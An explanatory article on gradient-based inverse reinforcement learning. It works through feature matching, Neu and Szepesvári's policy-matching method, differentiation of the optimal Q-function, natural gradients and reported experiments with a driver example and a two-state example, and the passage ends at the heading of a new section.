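# Gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning: recovering cost functions from expert demonstrations

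## What does it mean to recover a cost function from demonstrations?

Gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an expert's goal from expert demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. The methods assume that the expert acts well, or nearly well, by some unknown scoring rule that assigns a number to each state and action. They start with a guess at the rule, compute how someone following it would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the guess in a direction that reduces the difference. The rule is called a reward function if the expert tries to make the total large and a cost function if the expert tries to make it small, and one is the negative of the other.

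Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the problem of recovering a cost function from demonstrations to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control", and the term inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to Stuart Russell in 1998. In Russell's version, the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical surroundings. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell posed the problem within a Markov decision process, the mathematical setting for nearly all later work.

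### A driver, three places and a toll

Suppose a driver goes home from junction A every evening. The motorway takes six minutes and costs two euros in tolls. A side street takes three minutes to reach junction B, and a local road from there takes another five minutes to reach home. But on one attempt in five, roadworks on the side street force the driver back to A, which wastes the three minutes.

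A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states (A, B, home), a set of actions (the roads available at each), a table of probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less and the total stays finite even if the process never ends. This example uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and treats each road as one step.

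This driver minds a euro as much as two minutes. The motorway therefore has a reward of −10, the side street −3 and the local road −5. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the discounted reward the driver can expect from there on. The Q-function asks the same about a state and a first action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right],$$

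where every action after the first comes from $\pi$. The Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a').$$

The value $Q^*$ of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. Picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state gives an optimal policy.

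For the driver, $Q^*(A,\text{motorway})$ is −10. The side street is worth $-3 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times -5 + 0.2 \times V^*(A))$, which depends on the value of A itself. Value iteration solves this by starting from zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The estimate for the side street goes −3, −7.14, −7.89, −8.02 and settles near −8.05, which is better than −10, so the driver takes the side street. Value iteration always converges to $Q^*$, but it requires the transition probabilities and has to sweep over every state. Reinforcement learning covers the wider range of methods that find a good policy for a given reward, including ones that learn by trial and error without a table of probabilities.

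In the inverse problem, an observer knows the travel times, the toll and the roadworks, and sees the driver take the side street every evening. The observer doesn't know $\theta$, the number of minutes the driver would spend to save a euro. The motorway costs $6 + 2\theta$ and the side street costs 8.05 regardless of $\theta$, so the driver's choice makes sense only if $\theta$ is above about 1.02. The observer therefore learns a lower bound on $\theta$ from the demonstrations, but every value above it fits them equally well.

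### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The observer could have skipped $\theta$ and copied the driver. Behavioural cloning does this: it treats each state as an input and the expert's action as its label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, give a typical loss,

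$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,\bigl(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $d_E(s)$ is the share of time the expert spends in state $s$. In practice a learner estimates both from counts in the recordings.

Cloning is simple and can work very well. Osa and colleagues describe an early success, ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with one hidden layer of five units that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and drove it across North America. The weakness of cloning is that a state the expert never enters has $d_E(s) = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so the loss is the same whatever the policy does there. In a large state space, most states may go unvisited unless the number of recordings is enormous.

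A cloned policy's errors also compound, because small mistakes lead it into states the expert rarely visited, where it makes larger ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached, and the learner trains again with those labels added to the data. This helps a good deal, but the expert must stay available during training.

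IRL infers the reward from demonstrations and then plans with it. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues compares this with behavioral cloning, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no demonstrations to copy at intersections the expert never reached. A learner that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it on any street.

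Unlike plain behavioral cloning, planning with a recovered cost function requires a way to find out where actions lead, either from the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, or by trying actions out. Neu and Szepesvári note that a learner can estimate the dynamics from data unrelated to the expert, and the survey by Osa and colleagues covers methods that sample trajectories from the system without building a model of it.

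So IRL is not always better than cloning. Osa and colleagues suggest asking which description of the behaviour is more compact. Cloning is the natural choice when the direct mapping from states to actions is short. When the behaviour comes from planning over a long horizon, the reward is often far shorter than the policy it produces, so it takes less data to learn.

### Features, and what it takes to match an expert

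The reward is a short description only if it has few unknowns. A reward with a separate number for every state and action would be as hard to learn as the policy, so most early methods describe each state or action by a few features $\phi$ and assume a linear reward, $r = w \cdot \phi$, with unknown weights $w$. The driver's features are minutes and euros, and the weights are −1 and −2.

With a linear reward the weights come out of the expected sum, and the value of a policy becomes

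$$V^{\pi}=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. A policy's value depends on the policy only through this vector. Taking the motorway gives (6, 2), and persisting with the side street gives (8.05, 0).

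Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on this. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The learner does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without ever finding out what that standard is.

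Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves for the optimal policy under those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds has a bound that depends on the number of features $k$, the discount factor and $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of states. The same goes for the number of demonstrations: to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

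$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The guarantee is loose. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. For that grid, the formula gives roughly 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward at 95 per cent confidence. In the experiment, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. A baseline that copied the expert in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two cloned policies that used a single rule for each 16-by-16 block of cells never reached the expert's performance, because one rule per block was too coarse to match it. The comparison favours IRL somewhat, since its features were exactly the blocks used to build the true reward, and its planner was given the dynamics.

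### A supervised loss with a planner inside

Feature matching compares totals. It never asks whether the learner would take the same action as the expert in the same state, which is what cloning asks all the time. Neu and Szepesvári proposed keeping the cloning loss and changing where the policy comes from. Their learner has no policy parameters to adjust. It has reward parameters $\theta$, and its policy is whatever is nearly optimal for the reward $r_\theta$:

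$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_\theta = G(Q^{*}_{\theta}).$$

Here $Q^*_\theta$ is the optimal Q-function for $r_\theta$, and $G$ turns Q-values into action probabilities that strongly favour the best action. The loss comes from supervised learning and the policy from inverse reinforcement learning. Fitting the driver's choice at junction A now affects predictions at junctions where nobody has seen the driver, because the same dislike of tolls applies at all of them.

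The method finds $\theta$ by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step subtracts a small multiple $\alpha$ of the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss a little. Many such steps lead to a point where no small change lowers the loss further, though it may not be the best point overall.

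In the driver example, suppose the first guess is $\theta = 0$. The planner then prefers the six-minute motorway, but the driver takes the side street in the demonstrations, so the gradient step increases $\theta$. This works only because $G$ is smooth. Under a strict best-action rule, the policy would change only when $\theta$ passed 1.02, so the gradient would be zero everywhere else.

The whole procedure fits in five lines:

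```
choose starting reward parameters θ
repeat until the loss stops falling:
    π ← nearly optimal policy for the reward r_θ       (inner solve)
    g ← gradient of J(π) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − α·g                                        (outer step)
```

The third line requires solving a complete planning or reinforcement learning problem on every pass through the loop. Neu and Szepesvári called these repeated solves a significant barrier to using the method.

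### Why not stop at the policy?

Although the loss only measures behaviour, one reason to recover the reward is that people often cannot write it down. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, distance from the kerb and more. Both could drive, but neither believed they could confidently state the weights. In their experience, engineers tended to adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. In their driving simulator, two minutes of demonstrated driving was enough for the algorithm to reproduce each of five driving styles, judging by eye.

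People can also read a learned reward to see what the expert was trying to do. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as learning why an expert acts as well as how. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for a demonstrator who avoided other cars and +0.234 for one who tried to hit them. Abbeel and Ng note, however, that their theory guarantees only performance, not the weights.

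The most common argument for learning a cost is that it allows re-planning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's point that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, since even slight changes in the environment can disrupt a policy. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers learned a cost for foot placement from demonstrations, which let the planner choose footsteps on different terrain. The driver is a simpler example. If the roadworks get worse and turn back six attempts in ten, the side street's expected cost rises from 8.05 to about 10.4, while the motorway still costs 10. A clone keeps taking the side street, while a planner with the right reward switches to the motorway, provided its $\theta$ is close to the driver's 2 and not, say, 3, which fits the old demonstrations just as well.

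## How does a mismatch in behaviour become a gradient on the reward?

In policy matching, which Neu and Szepesvári proposed in 2007, the learner can change only the reward parameters $\theta$, but the loss compares action probabilities. The parameters determine the rewards, the rewards determine the optimal Q-function, the Q-function determines the policy, and the policy determines the loss. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient of the loss as a product of derivatives. Most of these are routine, but the derivative of the optimal Q-function $Q^*$ is harder because $Q^*$ is the solution of a planning problem and has no formula to differentiate. Neu and Szepesvári showed that computing it takes only one extra policy evaluation per parameter.

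### From the loss back to the Q-values

The loss is the squared cloning loss from the previous section, weighted by the expert's state visits $d_E(s)$. Its derivative with respect to one parameter $\theta_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k}=2\sum_{s,a}d_E(s)\,\bigl(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

Each term multiplies a mismatch by the sensitivity of that action's probability to the parameter.

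For the map from Q-values to action probabilities, Neu and Szepesvári used the Boltzmann policy,

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp[\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)]}{\sum_{b}\exp[\beta Q^*_\theta(s,b)]},$$

where the sharpness $\beta>0$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. With $\beta$ near zero, all actions are about equally likely. With a large $\beta$, the policy nearly always takes the best one. Differentiating gives

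$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_k}=\beta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k}-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,b)}{\partial\theta_k}\right).$$

Increasing $\theta_k$ makes an action more likely only if it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average increase over the policy's actions in that state. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state has no effect on behaviour there.

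### Differentiating the solution of a planning problem

The parameters affect $Q^*$ in two ways: they set the rewards along a route, and they decide which route is best. It looks as if the derivative should include the change in the best route. But if one action is strictly best in each state, a small enough change in the rewards leaves it best. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ stays the same and only the rewards along it change. Writing $\psi_k(s,a)$ for $\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)/\partial\theta_k$, this gives

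$$\psi_k(s,a)=\frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi^*(a'\mid s')\,\psi_k(s',a').$$

Compare this with the equation for the Q-function of a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a').$$

The equation for $\psi_k$ is the policy evaluation equation with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. Any routine that evaluates a policy can therefore compute $\psi_k$, with one run per parameter and no maximization over actions. The iteration starts from zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. It converges because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

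With a linear reward $r=w\cdot\phi$, the derivative of the reward with respect to $w_k$ is the feature $\phi_k$, so $\psi_k(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $k$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call $\psi_k$ the conditional feature expectation.

For the driver from the previous section, whose reward is minus the minutes and minus $\theta$ times the euros, the derivative of a Q-value with respect to $\theta$ is minus the expected discounted toll. At the guess $\theta=0$, the motorway is best. Taking it at junction A costs two euros, so its derivative is −2. The side street leads back to A one time in five, and from there the planner takes the motorway, so the expected discounted toll is $0.9\times0.2\times2=0.36$ and the derivative is −0.36. Increasing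 $\theta$ therefore lowers the motorway's Q-value faster than the side street's, which shifts the Boltzmann policy towards the side street, as needed to match the demonstrations.

The loss in this calculation uses the Boltzmann policy, while the fixed-point equation uses a greedy policy, which always takes the best action. This makes the model slightly inconsistent. Under it, the expert sometimes takes a worse action but values each action as if they will always take the best one afterwards.

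Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computed the derivative in two ways, by iterating a fixed-point equation and by inverting a matrix. Away from ties, a small change in the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so the matrix inverse gives the exact solution of the fixed-point equation, although they presented it as an approximation that ignores the policy's dependence on the reward. In their implementation, 100 iterations of policy matching on a sailing problem took 376 seconds with the fixed-point recursion and 48 seconds with the inverse.

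### Where the derivative breaks down

The argument fails when two actions tie for best, because a small change in the reward can then switch the optimal policy, and the slope of $Q^*$ can jump. For the driver this happens at $\theta\approx1.02$. Below that value, the Q-value of the side street falls by 0.36 for each unit of $\theta$. Above it, a driver turned back by the roadworks tries the side street again and never pays a toll, so the slope is zero.

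When the reward is linear in its weights, such kinks are rare. A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic policies, and the Q-value of each one is a linear function of the weights. $Q^*$ is the maximum of these functions, so it is piecewise linear, with kinks only where the maximum switches from one function to another. The kinks have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on one.

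Neu and Szepesvári proved a version that also covers nonlinear rewards, provided the reward's derivatives have a common bound. Their proof first shows that $Q^*$ is Lipschitz in $\theta$, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change. Suppose the reward changes by at most $R$ per unit of $\theta$, and run value iteration from $Q_0=0$. If one estimate changes by at most $L$ per unit, the next changes by at most $R+\gamma L$, because neither averaging over next states nor taking a maximum can amplify a difference. The bounds are therefore $R$, then $R+\gamma R$, and so on, up to

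$$|Q^*_\theta(s,a)-Q^*_{\theta'}(s,a)|\le\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

With a discount of 0.9, the optimal Q-function can change at most ten times as fast as the reward, so it is a Lipschitz function of the reward. By Rademacher's theorem, it is therefore differentiable except on a set of measure zero, the general form of "zero volume".

Neu and Szepesvári used subgradients to show that the fixed-point equation gives this derivative. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and, close to the point, rises above it by at most a vanishing amount. A function can have many subgradients at a kink, but where it has a derivative, that is the only subgradient. Neu and Szepesvári followed a subgradient through the steps of value iteration and showed that it converges to the solution of the fixed-point equation. They concluded that the solution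 is a subgradient of $Q^*$, and so equals the derivative wherever $Q^*$ has one.

*Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that this method cannot supply gradients everywhere in the parameter space. Points without a gradient are rare, but they include the obvious starting point of setting all the weights to zero, where every action ties in every state. The slope also jumps as the parameters cross a kink, so convergence results that assume a smooth loss don't apply.

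Another way to handle kinks is to change the Q-function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and proves that the resulting soft Q-function has a derivative at every parameter value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the first three derivatives of the optimal value for an agent that also earns a reward for randomness. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) keeps the maximum and uses a similar fixed-point equation to extend the almost-everywhere result to risk-sensitive agents.

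### A gradient worked by hand

This example uses a process with two states. In the first state, Left ends the episode with reward $a$. Right leads to the second state, where the episode gives reward $b$ one step later and then ends. The discount is 0.9, the sharpness is 1, and the expert goes Right 80 per cent of the time. The unknown parameters are $a$ and $b$.

The Q-values in the first state are $Q^*(\text{Left})=a$ and $Q^*(\text{Right})=0.9b$, so the probability of going Right is

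$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.9b-a)}}.$$

The second state has only one action, so every policy matches the expert there. If the first state has a weight of 1, the loss is $(p-0.8)^2$ for Right plus the same amount for Left, or $2(p-0.8)^2$.

Start from $a=b=0$. Then $p=0.5$ and the loss is 0.18. The loss changes with $p$ at a rate of $4(0.5-0.8)=-1.2$. The probability of Right changes with $a$ at a rate of $-p(1-p)=-0.25$ and with $b$ at a rate of $0.9\times0.25=0.225$. Multiplying along the chain gives the gradient:

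$$\nabla J=(-1.2\times-0.25,\;-1.2\times0.225)=(0.3,\,-0.27).$$

A step of size 1 against the gradient gives $a=-0.3$ and $b=0.27$. The gap between the two Q-values is now $0.9\times0.27+0.3=0.543$, which raises $p$ from 0.50 to about 0.63. A single observation about behaviour has lowered the reward for Left and raised a reward that arrives one step later.

If the second state has another action, with reward $c$, the value of going Right becomes $0.9\max(b,c)$. With $c=0$, this value is flat for negative $b$ and rises with slope 0.9 for positive $b$, with a kink at zero. If $b=-0.1$, the first state's behaviour has no influence on $b$, because an optimal agent would take the other action. The starting point $a=b=c=0$ is on the kink. Considering only the first state's part of the loss, the method returns the gradient $(0.3,-0.27,0)$ if it breaks the tie in favour of $b$ and $(0.3,0,-0.27)$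 if it favours $c$. A descent step along either gradient makes Right more likely, but the first raises $b$ and the second raises $c$. With a soft Q-function the value would be $0.9\ln(e^b+e^c)$, whose slope at the tie is 0.45 in both $b$ and $c$, so both rewards would rise equally.

### Measuring steps by their effect on the policy

The reward is ambiguous even with one action in the second state, because $p$ depends only on the difference $0.9b-a$. Adding 0.9 to $a$ and 1 to $b$ leaves the behaviour unchanged, and every pair with $0.9b-a=\ln4\approx1.39$ fits the expert perfectly. Rewards usually have many such redundant directions. The direction of the plain gradient also depends on the units of the parameters, which is another weakness.

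Neu and Szepesvári dealt with both by using the natural gradient, an idea due to Shun-ichi Amari. It measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes. Let $D$ be the matrix of policy derivatives, with a row for each state and action and a column for each parameter. A small step $\Delta$ changes the policy by about $D\Delta$, so the squared size of the change is

$$\lVert D\Delta\rVert^2=\Delta^{\top}M\Delta,\qquad M=D^{\top}D.$$

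A small parameter step $\Delta$ moves the policy by a squared distance of $\Delta^\top M\Delta$, where $M$ is the metric that distances between policies induce on the parameters. Among all steps with the same small effect on the policy, $\Delta^\top M\Delta=\varepsilon^2$, the natural gradient step lowers the loss most. To first order, a step changes the loss by $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is the plain gradient. Minimising this under the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier gives $M\Delta=-c\,g$ for some positive $c$.

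If $M$ had an inverse, the step would be $-cM^{-1}g$. But a redundant direction changes the parameters without changing the policy, so $M$ maps it to zero and has no inverse. The equation still has solutions, because the loss depends on the parameters only through the policy and $g$ has no component along a redundant direction. It has infinitely many, since adding any redundant step to one solution gives another. As *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) explains for the general case, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $M^\dagger$ selects the shortest. The update is

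$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha M^{\dagger}g.$$

In the two-state example at $a=b=0$, the metric and the natural gradient are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.125&-0.1125\\-0.1125&0.10125\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^\dagger g\approx(1.33,\,-1.19).$$

$M$ maps the redundant direction $(0.9,1)$ to zero. A natural step of size 0.5 gives $a\approx-0.66$ and $b\approx0.60$. The gap between the Q-values is then 1.2, and $p$ is about 0.77.

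This lands so near 0.8 because the natural gradient step here matches a Gauss–Newton step. *Efficient Natural Gradient Descent Methods for Large-Scale PDE-Based Optimization Problems* (2022) points out that the two methods are the same for a least-squares loss when the natural gradient uses the ordinary squared distance. Gauss–Newton replaces the model with a straight-line approximation and solves the resulting problem exactly. Here the straight line reaches $p=0.8$, while the true curve flattens out slightly short of it. The step size is 0.5 because the derivative of a square brings in a factor of 2. A second step reaches 0.799. With several states the match is looser, because Neu and Szepesvári measured distances between policies without weights, while their loss weights each state by how often the expert visits it.

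The natural gradient reached 0.77 and the plain gradient 0.63 only because of the step sizes chosen. Both steps point the same way, and a plain step of size 2.2 would also have reached 0.77. The two methods differ when the units change. If we set $b = 10b'$, the plain gradient with respect to $b'$ is −2.7, so a step of size 1 sends $b$ to 27 and the policy almost always goes Right. The natural step of size 0.5 still gives $p\approx0.77$.

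It does not give the same reward, however. In the new units the natural step ends at $a\approx-0.015$ and $b\approx1.32$, rather than at the earlier $(-0.66, 0.60)$. The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest of the equally good steps, and which step is shortest depends on the units. In *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) proved that when parameters are redundant, a smooth and invertible change of parameters leaves the natural gradient's direction on the model unchanged but can change its direction in parameter space. They argue that only the direction on the model matters for performance. In policy matching the model is the set of policies, so this result is reassuring for imitating the expert but less so for interpreting the reward.

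The natural gradient does not make step sizes safe either. Suppose the first guess is $a=5$ and $b=0$, so the learner goes Right with probability 0.0067. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny, and a plain step of size 1 moves $p$ only to 0.0070. The loss is nearly flat wherever the learner is confidently wrong. The natural gradient overcompensates for the small factor. A step of size 0.5 raises the Q-value of Right relative to Left by about 119 and carries $p$ past 0.8 to almost exactly 1, where the loss is nearly flat again.

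Plateaus also mean that the loss isn't convex, so descent may stop at a point that is only locally best. In their paper on parsers, Neu and Szepesvári write that the problem is convex only if the expert is deterministic and visits every state. The Boltzmann version can be non-convex even then. If the two-state expert always goes Right, the loss is $2(1-p)^2$, which is concave in $0.9b-a$ wherever $p$ is below one third. This loss also has no minimum at any finite reward, since it keeps falling as $0.9b-a$ grows.

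### What the experiments found

Neu and Szepesvári first tested policy matching on 10-by-10 grids, where a move north, south, east or west succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The true reward was a linear combination of five more or less random features, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The demonstrations were 10 trajectories of 100 steps each from the optimal policy.

The experiments compared three gradient methods with the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The gradient methods were plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, which adapts the step size for each parameter. All the methods ran for 100 iterations, and the learning rates for the gradient methods were tuned by hand.

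Neu and Szepesvári tested the original features and two harder conditions. In one, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, which mixes and rescales them but still lets the learner represent the true reward. In the other, they added random noise of up to half a feature's maximum, so the learner no longer had the right features. The table gives the mean error, with its deviation in brackets. The error is the squared policy loss of the optimal policy for the recovered reward, and lower is better.

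| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

On the original features, the plain gradient has the lowest mean error, about a fifth of the natural gradient's. Neu and Szepesvári found that it did best with few demonstrations, but the natural gradient overtook it with many. The more elaborate methods do better when the features are badly scaled or wrong. The plain gradient's error is 23 times larger on the transformed features than on the original ones, although it converged to good solutions with more iterations. With noisy features, the natural gradient and RPROP had about an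 eighth to a seventh of the plain gradient's mean error.

RPROP's good results suggest that much of the benefit comes from sensible step sizes. However, RPROP with natural gradients did much worse than the other versions.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. In theory, an invertible transformation of the features does not change the natural gradient's path through the space of policies, at least for very small steps. Yet the natural gradient's mean error falls from 0.0051 to 0 after such a transformation. Finite steps, different step sizes or different random draws must explain that drop, and any of them could also explain the gap of 0.004 between the plain and natural gradients on the original features.

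The comparison with max margin is biased in both directions. Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy max margin found in 100 iterations, which favours max margin. But the error measures disagreement with the expert's actions, which policy matching minimises and max margin doesn't. A max-margin policy could collect nearly the expert's total reward while often choosing different actions.

Their other test was a sailing problem on a 4-by-4 lake. At each waypoint the sailor picks one of eight legs, the wind shifts at random, and the aim is to arrive as quickly as possible. The reward has six features, weighted −1 for sailing away from the wind, −2 for sailing down it, −3 for across it, −4 for up it, −100,000 for straight into it, and −3 for delay. After 1,000 iterations, averaged over five runs, the policy learned with natural gradients disagreed with the expert's in a clearly smaller fraction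 of states than the policy learned with max margin did.

A learned policy can agree with the expert in most states and still earn far less reward. When Ratia and colleagues retested policy matching on a sailing task with the same weights and 5,120 demonstrations, the learned policy agreed with the expert in 90.9 per cent of states, but its average total reward was −1,630, compared with the expert's −11.76. They traced most of the shortfall to a few wrong actions that sailed into the wind. Each of these reduces the reward by 100,000, so roughly one such mistake in every sixty voyages would explain the gap. The squared loss treats these mistakes like any others and gives them little weight if the expert rarely visits the states where they occur. A likelihood loss with the same kind of gradient produced a policy that matched the expert's average reward, though it agreed with the expert in only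 slightly more states (93.9 per cent).

In a grid problem where the agent had to walk a narrow passage beside a pit, policy matching did much better, earning over 0.95 compared with the expert's 0.996. Ratia and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to runs that got stuck in local minima.

The method has also worked with thousands of parameters. Neu and Szepesvári used it to train a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A partly built parse tree is a state, applying a grammar rule is an action, and the rewards are 3,392 rule scores. On newspaper sentences of up to 15 words, policy matching with a penalty on large scores reached an F1 of 88.6 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the standard statistical baseline. F1 combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. Cross-validation showed a smaller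 gain, from 86.1 to 88.5 per cent, and no significant advantage over the two best rival methods. Parsing is unusually convenient because the transitions are deterministic and a standard parsing algorithm solves the planning problem exactly.

### Does feature matching depend on the scale of the features?

Abbeel and Ng guaranteed that a learner using feature matching will earn within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's reward if its feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Neu and Szepesvári objected that this holds only if the learner already knows the right scale for each feature, and they write that this problem led them to their method.

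Their example has two features, each with a weight of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. The expert's feature totals are $(0,\mu_2)$ and the learner's are $(-\varepsilon,\mu_2)$, so the two are $\varepsilon$ apart. (The paper prints the learner's second total as 0. That would put the policies further apart than $\varepsilon$, and the algebra that follows needs $\mu_2$.) If the features are then multiplied by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the learner's reward as a fraction of the expert's is

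$$1-\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_2},$$

which falls without limit as $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ grows. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\mu_2=1$. In the original units the expert earns 0.71 and the learner 0.64, or 90 per cent. Multiply the first feature by 100, and the expert still earns 0.71 while the learner earns −6.4.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Multiplying a feature by 100 while keeping its weight fixed changes the reward, because the expert now cares 100 times as much about that feature. If the weight shrank by the same factor, as it would in a change of units, the learner would still earn 90 per cent. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, but in the original units the first weight is now 71. Without that assumption, their inequality bounds the shortfall by $\varepsilon$ times the length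 of the weight vector, which is about 7.1 here and equals the learner's loss. They also guarantee only a small absolute shortfall, not a good ratio of the learner's total to the expert's, and that ratio can be terrible whenever the expert's total is close to zero.

Another, smaller mismatch is that Abbeel and Ng's features lie between 0 and 1, so no total can be negative. This is easy to fix by setting the learner's first total to $+\varepsilon$ and giving the feature a negative weight, as one would for collisions.

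The guarantee is still hard to use in practice, because someone has to choose units and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ without knowing the weights. In the sailing problem, scaling the weights down to fit the assumption shrinks a difference of one unit of sailing time to about a hundred-thousandth. The tolerance would have to be even smaller to make the learner sail efficiently, and Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their algorithm also picks the weights with the widest margin among vectors of limited length, so changing the units can change the policies it finds.

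Neu and Szepesvári later claimed that policy matching avoids the issue because it measures distances between probability distributions. This is true only of its loss, which doesn't change when features and weights rescale together. Plain gradient descent on that loss still depends on scale, as its errors on the transformed features and the step that sent $b$ to 27 show. Making the descent path insensitive to scale as well requires the natural gradient.

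### Limits of the 2007 method

Every outer step requires computing a new optimal policy and then doing a policy evaluation for each parameter. On a grid with 100 states and five features, 100 steps take little computation. For larger problems, Neu and Szepesvári suggested updating the reward and the policy in parallel at different speeds, since a small change in one should cause only a small change in the other.

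The method also needs the transition probabilities, both to plan and to compute the derivative, so an error in them affects the gradient through both the optimal policy and the fixed-point equation. The learner also has to observe the states, or features rich enough to replace them.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, and the experiments stored a separate value for each one. Large problems need function approximation, where a model with far fewer parameters estimates the Q-values. The estimated best action may then be wrong in some states, and the fixed-point equation would use the wrong policy there. Neu and Szepesvári left open whether their method would still work with function approximation.

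## Which measure of fit should the gradient improve?

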